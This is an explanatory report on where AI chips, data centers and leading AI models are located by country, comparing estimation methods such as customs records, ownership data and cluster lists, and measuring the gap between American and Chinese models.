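# Where frontier AI models and AI data centers are located: the distribution across countries

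## What AI data centers and frontier models are, and why their location matters

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. Companies develop and run these models in AI data centers, which are groups of buildings full of processors designed for AI work. AI compute, the computing capacity of those processors, is distributed very unevenly across countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about three-quarters of the total performance of AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. However, a company from one country can run a data center in another and rent it to a developer in a third, so several countries can correctly be said to have the compute in a single building.

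### Chips and the buildings that hold them

An AI chip is a processor that can do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is the arithmetic AI models need. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers originally developed for computer graphics. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon designs the Trainium series, and Huawei, in China, designs the Ascend series. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia's chips accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use.

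Most of these companies design their chips and have them made by TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan and which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC combines each chip with fast memory from SK Hynix or Samsung of South Korea, or Micron of the United States. It relies on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. Huawei is the main exception, because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC and its chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain.

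One chip is far too slow to produce a frontier model, so operators join thousands of them. They mount the chips close together in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall, because chips that work on the same model must exchange data constantly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts of power, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and large cooling units outside the building release the heat into the air. Those units are visible from space, which helps outsiders find AI data centers and estimate their size.

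An AI data center is often a whole campus. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and have the same hardware owner or the same operator (the company that runs the site).

Many of the operators are cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet to anyone who pays. The largest are known as hyperscalers. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, study six: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. Their customers choose a cloud region, a group of linked data centers in one area that the company offers as a single location. AI developers are often customers too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database warns that the arrangement at a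 given site is often secret.

### Training and inference

Training is the process that produces a model. A model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, most of them called weights, determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, chips process billions or trillions of examples and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes a first stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a second stage that refines the result for particular uses.

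In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier model takes about 10^26 calculations. If every person on Earth did one calculation per second, it would take about 400 million years to do that many. This figure covers only the final version of the model, and developers use several times as much compute on experiments and on models they never release.

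Inference is running a finished model for its users. By the same account, one chatbot response takes on the order of 10^14 calculations, so a trillion responses use about as much computing as one final training run. A service with a billion users reaches a trillion responses after a thousand per user, and ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use considerably more computing per request than chatbots do.

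Training and inference have different location requirements. A training run usually needs many chips in one place, but no user is waiting for its output. Inference consists of small tasks that an operator can spread over many sites, and a user is waiting for each result.

How a developer releases a model determines who can run inference with it. The weights of a closed model stay on servers the developer has chosen, and users reach the model through a website or a software interface. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which USCC, a US commission on relations with China, wrote for Congress, lists DeepSeek V4 from China and gpt-oss from the American company OpenAI as examples. A government can run either model on chips in its own country even if no AI developer is based there, and the model's developer cannot recall the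 copy.

### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is misleading. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, the type in widest use in 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

These operations are calculations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work, and an H100 can perform just under 2 × 10^15 of them per second. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s amount to 2.3 million H100e. These speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations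 had grown only 2.6 times, so the H100e count considerably understated the growth in capacity for agents.

The other common measure is electric power. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, or roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the rest of the data center about doubles that, so a gigawatt supports about half a million chips. Few countries have large enough power grids to host AI on the American scale. Epoch AI projected that AI data centers in the United States would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average electricity generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom.

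Some data center power figures count only the computing equipment (IT power), while others add cooling and other overheads (total facility power). The 96 sites that Epoch AI covered in late 2026 had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total facility power. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Capacity can be installed, meaning it is running now, or announced, meaning it is still planned or under construction.

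Comparing sites requires both megawatts and H100e, because computing capacity per megawatt varies. The largest site by IT power in the same data, Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had less power, at 946 megawatts, but 1,112,000 H100e, or about 50% more per megawatt. The likely reason is that Amazon installs its own Trainium chips, while SpaceXAI relies mainly on Nvidia's.

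### Where the frontier begins

Most definitions of frontier models are based on capability, but models can also be classified by the compute used to train them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) explicitly sets no threshold for training compute. California's law on frontier models, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

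Developers can work out in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as frontier models use more compute. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing around fivefold per year. At that rate, a training run that matched the frontier would use one twenty-fifth as much compute as a frontier run two years later. Capability is a better test for comparing countries, because developers with fewer chips may still produce a model close to the best, and a compute threshold would leave that model out. However, a capability test leaves some vagueness about how close to the best a model must be to count as frontier.

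### Four ways a data center can belong to a country

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examines how far countries control the AI compute they depend on. It considers how much compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. Who uses the compute also matters, because so much of it is for rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*, for instance, estimates how much compute the leading developers use, as distinct from how much they own.

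In a hypothetical case, a company headquartered in Singapore runs a data center full of Nvidia chips outside Lisbon. It rents the entire site to a developer in São Paulo, which is using the site to train a language model.

| Link | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | On whose soil does the data center stand? | Portugal |
| Operator | Where is the company that runs it based? | Singapore |
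| Chips | Where did companies design or make the chips? | United States |
| Users | Where are those who use the compute? | Brazil |

Each of these countries has something the others lack. Portugal can send inspectors to the site or cut off its electricity. Singapore can give orders to the company's management, although how far those orders apply abroad is a separate legal question. The United States could have blocked the export of the chips and can still block the next shipment. Brazil gets the model, but the developer can keep training at the Portuguese site only while the lease lasts.

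The example is simpler than many real cases. TSMC probably fabricated the chips, which would add Taiwan as a fifth country, and the people who chat with the model may live in Angola. Still, the example shows why statistics on national compute can disagree without any of them being wrong. A map of data centers would place this one in Portugal, and a ranking of operators would list it under Singapore. Brazil would appear only in an estimate of who uses the compute, which is usually the hardest of these to find out.

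### Reasons to care about location, and a reason not to

The legal argument for hosting AI compute is that states can enforce their rules most easily within their own territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest, for example, that a host country could require an audit of a model's data and algorithms before training may begin.

Location also matters because a country that relies on compute abroad could lose access to it in a shortage or a political dispute. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reports that governments worldwide are investing heavily to avoid depending too much on foreign AI providers.

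A data center's distance from users adds little to the time they wait for a chatbot's answer. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas takes about 12.5 milliseconds to reach New York and four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a chatbot needs around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. The added delay can still spoil a conversation with a voice assistant.

Governments also hope data centers will bring income and skills. The OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, but construction lasts only a couple of years. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks, which most countries would have to import.

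Location may not matter, mainly because anyone with money and an internet connection can buy computing across borders. Cloud and policy experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers outside the United States could usually send their training work to American cloud regions with no significant loss of performance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can be worth more than controlling it.

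This seems right for commercial use in ordinary times. It does much less to address the worry about assured access, since a contract with a foreign cloud company is only as safe as relations between the governments involved. Hosting data centers at home does not fully remove that worry either, because in most cases a country will still have to fill them with chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese company made. Brookings (2026) finds chokepoints at every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models, and recommends that countries spread their dependence over several partners instead of trying to own everything.

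## How much AI compute each country has, and how it is estimated

The United States has received about 72% of the AI compute that companies have installed or bought since 2022, and China about 10%. Epoch AI published these figures in October 2026, and they are probably the best available on where the chips are. They are estimates because nobody keeps a public register of AI chips. Estimates of China's share using different methods range from 5% to 15%.

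| Method | What it measures | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building count | Data centers of every kind and size | 2025 | 5,427 sites | 449 sites |
| Known clusters | Performance of the AI clusters on a list | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chip owners | Compute by the owner's home country | End of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% |
| Customs records | Compute by the country where chips end up | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |

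### Counting buildings

Data centers are the easiest thing to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a 2025 count by Cloudscene, a data center directory, which lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom, 449 in China, 153 in India and 144 in Poland.

Ranking countries by their number of data centers gives a small server hall the same weight as a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and it includes data centers that do no AI work. Stanford HAI warns that the counts don't reflect size, computing capacity or how heavily operators use each site. Below first place, the ranking is nearly useless for comparing AI compute. For example, it puts Germany ahead of China, although Germany has only a marginal share of the world's known AI clusters.

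The size of data centers matters because a few sites hold a large part of the world's AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports on an Epoch AI inventory of just over 60 very large sites that were running or under construction in July 2026. Together they had about 12 million H100e, an average of around 200,000 each, which was roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of the sites were in China. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' counts of cloud regions have a similar limit, since they show where customers can rent AI chips but not how many chips there are.

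### The world total

Epoch AI estimates the world's AI compute from chip sales. It uses earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips each of the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) has delivered, then converts each type to H100-equivalents (H100e). From these data, Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from about 50,000 in early 2022. The chips alone had a rated power of 11.8 gigawatts. Multiplying this by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networks and other equipment gives 29.6 gigawatts for the data centers as a whole.

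Stanford HAI's world total for the end of 2025 is probably too low. The total rises by 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, which suggests that Stanford HAI compiled it before all the fourth-quarter sales were known. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

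If the 12 million H100e in Liang's report were 27% of the world's compute, the total had reached about 44 million by July 2026. That is plausible, because Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total has grown about 3.3 times per year since 2022, fast enough to go from 20 million to 40 million in seven months. But growth may be slowing. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total's growth will eventually slow to match.

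National shares go out of date quickly because the stock of chips is growing so fast. Chip designers delivered about 60% of the end-of-2025 total during 2025, and a share from May 2025 describes a stock that had roughly quadrupled by July 2026.

The total leaves out smaller chip designers, including every Chinese designer except Huawei. It also counts chips when they are delivered, and Epoch AI notes that they may take more time to come online. The total is therefore somewhat higher than installed capacity for the designers it covers.

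### Listing the known clusters

One way to estimate each country's share is to list AI clusters, which are groups of AI chips connected so that they can work on the same task. Epoch AI's researchers searched press releases, news reports and other public sources for clusters. They recorded each cluster's location, owner, and type and number of chips, along with how certain they were that it existed or would be built. Where a company had given only a site's power capacity, they estimated the number of chips from that. They then added up the performance of the existing clusters in each country. This gave the United States about three-quarters of the total and China 15%, as of May 2025. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had very small shares.

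These are shares of the performance in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset, which covered only a fraction of the world's AI compute. The dataset includes only clusters that someone has published information about. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used the same data through July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

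This could make 15% an underestimate of China's true share, but the list also missed a great deal of American compute, which could make it an overestimate. The list probably missed that compute because cloud companies spread many of their chips over sites that attract little attention. The estimates based on chip sales and shipments put China's share well below 15%.

### How planned data centers put the United Arab Emirates in second place

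Epoch AI's list also includes clusters that companies have announced but not built. These entries are useful for studying plans, but counting them in country totals has produced at least one badly wrong ranking. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* added up 746 entries by country and put the United States first with 39.7 million H100e and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second with 23.1 million. China was seventh with 400,000, behind Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India. Voronoi, a data graphics website, repeated the ranking as if the UAE already had its 23.1 million.

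Two projects that Epoch AI marks as planned in the underlying table make up 97% of the UAE's total in the ranking. One is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, listed for 2030 at 20 million H100e. The other is the second phase of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project listed for 2029 at 2.5 million H100e. The totals for the next four countries also consist almost entirely of planned projects.

| Country | Total in the ranking (million H100e) | Large planned entries (million H100e) |
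|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The UAE's total is weak even as a forecast. Epoch AI calls the 20 million "a very rough estimate" based on the campus's stated power capacity and completion year. That is 4 million H100e per gigawatt, more than three times Colossus 2's ratio in late 2026, so the estimate depends on chips improving a great deal by 2030. TRG Datacenters also appears to have counted Stargate UAE twice, since that project is part of the larger campus. The American total seems to include a separate 20 million H100e for a rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI had marked as unlikely.

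Simple arithmetic shows that something is wrong with the ranking. Its ten countries have a total of about 79 million H100e, around four times as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. The ranking also lists only 188,000 chips for the UAE, so each would have to be as fast as 123 H100s, far beyond any real chip. The UAE figures probably don't match because Epoch AI's table includes an estimate of computing power for the Emirati plans but no number of chips.

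China ranks so low in TRG Datacenters' list partly because little is known about its plans. The Federal Reserve charts existing and planned clusters separately, and leaves China out of the planned chart for this reason. TRG Datacenters in effect compared what other countries hoped to have by around 2030 with an incomplete list of what China had in 2025. China still had the most clusters, with 230 to the United States' 187.

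The Chinese figure also gives a rough idea of how incomplete the list was. If 400,000 H100e were 15% of the list's existing compute, its existing clusters had about 2.7 million H100e in total, or only around a fifth of the world total in mid-2025.

### Following the chips through customs

Epoch AI uses customs records from around the world to estimate where AI chips end up, without having to find each data center. Nearly all advanced AI chips start out in Taiwan, where companies package them with their memory. Most must then cross a border to reach a data center, and customs agencies record the shipments. Chips that China makes for itself need not cross a border, so the estimate also uses data on domestic production, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains.

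Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have about 18%. Leaving out compute from before 2022 hardly affects these shares, because there was very little of it by current standards.

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same study, also reports that the United States had 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. These figures deserve more caution than the 72% and 10%, which come from Epoch AI's own summary. The article also describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, although it is an independent organization.

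If the 78% is right, the American share has been rising. At recent growth rates, about two-fifths of all the compute since 2022 would have arrived in the first half of 2026. For the overall share to be 72%, the United States must then have received about 68% of the compute before 2026:

0.4 × 78% + 0.6 × 68% = 72%

If China has 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, its chips must be slower than average. Dividing a country's share of compute by its share of chips gives the power of its average chip relative to the world average:

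China: 0.10 ÷ 0.18 = 0.56

Everywhere else: 0.90 ÷ 0.82 = 1.10

The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere (0.56 ÷ 1.10 = 0.51). Rounding makes little difference, since a Chinese share of compute from 9.5% to 10.5% gives a ratio between 0.48 and 0.53. Counting chips alone would put China's share of compute at nearly twice its actual level. 何 reports that Epoch AI attributes the gap to export controls and to China's heavier use of less powerful chips.

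Customs records have weaknesses too. A chip can pass through several countries, inside a server for part of the way, and the countries at either end of a shipment may record it differently. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An estimate of either country's compute could change considerably depending on which record a researcher trusts.

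Customs records also give no information about who owns or rents a chip after it arrives.

### Assigning chips to their owners

Epoch AI estimates ownership by taking the sales data it used for the world total and dividing the chips among the companies that bought them. Google's TPUs are mostly simple to assign, because Google designs them and owns most of them. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's disclosures with its customers' capital spending, analysts' estimates, press reports of large purchases, and what it knows about particular data centers. Epoch AI says it relies heavily on analysts' public research, so errors in that research will carry over into its estimates.

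Epoch AI can often attribute chips to China by their model. Nvidia and AMD designed the H800, H20 and MI308X to comply with American export controls, and Epoch AI infers that companies based in China bought the vast majority of them. It combines these with Huawei's Ascend chips in a single category that covers both private companies and the state.

By this method, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Each of the leading American hyperscalers owned more than all Chinese companies combined. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

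The estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China and foreign compute that Chinese companies rent. A ranking of owners would also greatly understate the importance of Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent almost all their compute.

### Why the estimates for China differ

Counting smuggled chips would close most of the gap between the 5% and 10% figures for China's share of the world's compute. A share of just over 5% gives China about 1 million of the world's 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought another 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Adding these would raise China's total to about 1.7 million, or between 8% and 9% of the world's compute. The world total would stay the same because the sales data already included the smuggled chips under other owners.

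Smuggling is hard to measure, and Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e have been smuggled into China. That would give China about 6.5% to 13% of the world's compute, and the customs estimate of 10% falls within that range. Customs records may also include some of the smuggled chips, as the trade with Malaysia suggests.

The definitions also differ in ways that are harder to quantify. The customs estimate includes foreign-owned data centers in China, while the owner estimate instead includes data centers that Chinese companies own abroad. The customs estimate also extends further into 2026, but that probably does not explain the gap, since China's share by ownership had been falling.

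Chinese data give some independent support for the owner estimate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, from a Chinese computing conference. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, measured here on 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about half its 8-bit speed. That is roughly 800,000 H100e, or 6% of the world total at the time. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, which is just over 1 million H100e and very close to the owner estimate. The match may be partly luck, because the Chinese figure could cover a somewhat different set of chips.

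The cluster list's 15% is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. It is older, and China's share was higher then, but the Chinese conference figure for almost the same date comes to only about 6%. Even with Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, China would have had less than 12% in June. A more likely explanation is that the list happened to include a larger fraction of China's compute than of America's. 10% is therefore a better figure than 15% for the share of chips in China.

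None of these methods captures all the compute that Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically enter China, and chips that a Chinese company rents abroad appear under the host country or the foreign owner. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses two approaches. One adds up the chips that China could have obtained by every possible route, and the other estimates the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The second approach should include compute rented abroad, but it requires good guesses about how much compute each model needs and how many people use it.

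### How concentrated AI compute is

Economists often measure the concentration of a market by squaring each participant's share and adding up the squares. The result is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is 1 if one participant has everything and close to 0 if many have tiny shares. Applied to the customs estimate, the United States and China contribute:

0.72² + 0.10² = 0.518 + 0.010 = 0.528

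The remaining 18% belongs to other countries. It would add almost nothing to the index if it were spread thinly over many countries, and 0.18², or 0.032, if a single country had all of it. The index must therefore be between 0.528 and 0.561.

The inverse of the index, sometimes called the effective number of countries, is the number of countries with equal shares that would produce the same concentration. Here it is between 1.8 and 1.9. It would be 1 if the United States had all the compute, and 10 if ten countries had equal shares. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so a value near 2 does not mean that the two are close to equal.

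The uncertainty about China's share has little effect on this result, because the American share dominates the sum. If China had 15% instead of 10% and the United States still had 72%, the effective number of countries would still be about 1.8. If 78% of the new compute in early 2026 went to the United States, the effective number for that new compute was lower, between 1.5 and 1.6, however the other countries divided the rest.

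These numbers count compute by the country where it is located. Compute is probably even more concentrated when counted by the owner's country, because the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That share excludes CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and all other American owners.

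## Which countries build the leading models

By the broadest common count, AI models are less concentrated in a few countries than the chips developers train them on. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. China has nearly a third of the year's 95 notable models but about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Its share of models is much smaller under stricter definitions of a leading model. In October 2026, two American companies held the top five places in one widely used ranking, and the best Chinese models were several months behind.

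### How a model gets onto the list

A notable model is one that Epoch AI has marked as important in its database of AI models. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, or historical significance. It also qualifies if it cost at least $1 million to train or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is more, or if it was the best in the world at some task, usually according to a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Epoch AI's staff can also add models that they judge equally notable.

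Very different models meet these criteria. GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, qualifies because it beat other weather models, while a chatbot could qualify through popularity alone. The count therefore covers important releases, many of which are not frontier models.

It also depends on which models Epoch AI's staff have found so far. They try to add prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Stanford HAI copied the data on February 12, 2026, so its copy may lack some less prominent models from the preceding months. Epoch AI says Chinese models have historically been less likely to count as notable, and it dropped the notability requirement when it studied trends in Chinese training compute.

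A few companies account for much of each country's total. In 2025, OpenAI released 19 notable models and Google released 12, together one more than China's total of 30. Alibaba released 11 of China's 30, and LG AI Research released 4 of South Korea's 5. A country's rank can therefore change when one company releases several models instead of one.

Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution based there. A model with authors in two countries can count once for each. Epoch AI instead records the country or countries associated with the organization that developed the model. Neither rule depends on where the model was trained. If a Brazilian developer trained a model on rented chips in Portugal, it would count only for Brazil.

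### Google DeepMind and the British count

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is hard to classify under either rule. It was founded in London and still has its headquarters there, but Google owns it and it has large teams in the United States.

Stanford HAI includes DeepMind's research under Google when it counts models by organization. Its count by country gives the United Kingdom one model. This seems inconsistent with the author rule, under which a Gemini model with even one author at a British institution should also count for the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI probably treated DeepMind's London staff as working for an American institution. If all 12 of Google's models also counted for the United Kingdom, it would rank third in the world, with more than twice South Korea's total.

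Epoch AI's treatment is also inconsistent. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI states that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 came from the United States, but the table behind that statement lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. In December 2025, DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the table, 154. Britain shares credit for that model if DeepMind is counted under both countries, but has no frontier model if DeepMind is counted only as American.

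The better rule depends on the purpose of the count. Author affiliation is a reasonable guide to where the expertise is. Ownership is a better guide to control, because Google's management can decide where to train Gemini and when to release it. It makes more sense to count Gemini as American when comparing countries' power over frontier AI, although the British government has some influence over a laboratory on its territory.

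### Counting by training compute

Another way to identify the leading models is to set a minimum amount of training compute. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts models trained with more than 10^23 operations, an amount of compute that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. That threshold is low by current standards, one-thousandth of the 10^26 operations in California's law on frontier models.

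Epoch AI's estimates for some models of 2025 show how much the choice of threshold matters:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145.3 |
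| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

All six models are far above the 10^23 threshold. Three American models and one Chinese model exceed 10^25. Only the two Grok models, from Elon Musk's AI company, exceed 10^26.

The highest threshold gives a poor list of the best models, since it includes Grok 3 and leaves out GPT-5, which scored 11 points higher. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came within about 2 points of Grok 4 with roughly 1/120 of the training compute, although it was released four months later. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but even if its figures were several times too high or too low, training compute would still be a weak guide to which of these models was more capable.

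When countries are compared by total training compute instead of number of models, the largest models dominate the totals. The American model Grok 4 used 33 times as much training compute as the Chinese model Qwen3-Max. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg sums the compute estimates for each year's notable models and divides a multinational model's compute equally among its countries. By this measure, the United States and China have nearly all the training compute, and South Korea's five models account for very little of it.

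The split between the United States and China is less reliable. Poleg's method can use only models that Epoch AI has estimates for, and Epoch AI has none for Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It has estimates for most of the leading Chinese models, whose developers publish more about them, so the calculation probably understates the American share.

### The top of the current rankings

Capability rankings can compare models even when their training compute is unknown. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, published a new version of its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Moonshot's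 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model.

The American lead then grew. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November, 65 points, 19 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put the gap at 11 to 12 points on December 4, but that figure matches the gap to the October leaders and leaves out Fable 5.2.

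Other tests rank the American companies differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. The paper also calls Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $26.54 per task to test Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, so many users with access to the world's best model will reasonably choose a cheaper one.

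The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the previous version of the Intelligence Index, the same Chinese model scored 55 points and ranked fourth overall, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12 in the new version. This may be because 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates its score.

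However, Chinese models sometimes do well on private tests. Moonshot's previous model came second in July on AA-Briefcase, an entirely private set of office tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). It scored 1,543 to Claude Fable 5's 1,574 and beat every OpenAI model. The new index also replaced several tests with harder ones, which tends to spread the best models further apart. Both changes came at the same time, so it is hard to know how much each widened the gap.

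### The lag in months

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier on the ECI by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points because it does not depend on an index's scale.

More recent estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States because the leading open-weight models have been Chinese. Counterpoint Research (2026) judged in July that no Western open-weight model was as capable as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months, or 8 ECI points. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives the same figure.

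The estimated lag also depends on how a researcher matches trailing models to earlier leaders. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a trailing model will rarely have exactly the same score as an earlier leader. Measuring from the leader that scored just below it overstates the lag, and measuring from the leader that scored just above it understates the lag.

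For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released on January 20, 2025, scored 139.3 on the ECI. That puts it between two OpenAI models on Epoch AI's list of frontier models: o1-mini, with 136.6 in September 2024, and o1, with 142.7 in December. R1 was therefore 4.3 months behind measured from o1-mini's release, 1.1 months behind measured from o1's, and about 2.9 months behind measured from a straight line between the two. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trends to both countries' models, which seems sensible because the result then depends less on any one model's release date.

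Many estimates also measure the lag only when a new model has just narrowed it. According to EconoTimes, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an earlier American model after 93 days, as measured by Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, so if no better Chinese model had appeared by December 4, the lag had grown by 42 days, to about four and a half months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* similarly measures the lag for open-weight models that set a new record for their group. That lag fell from 9.8 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026, but the average would be longer if it included the days between records.

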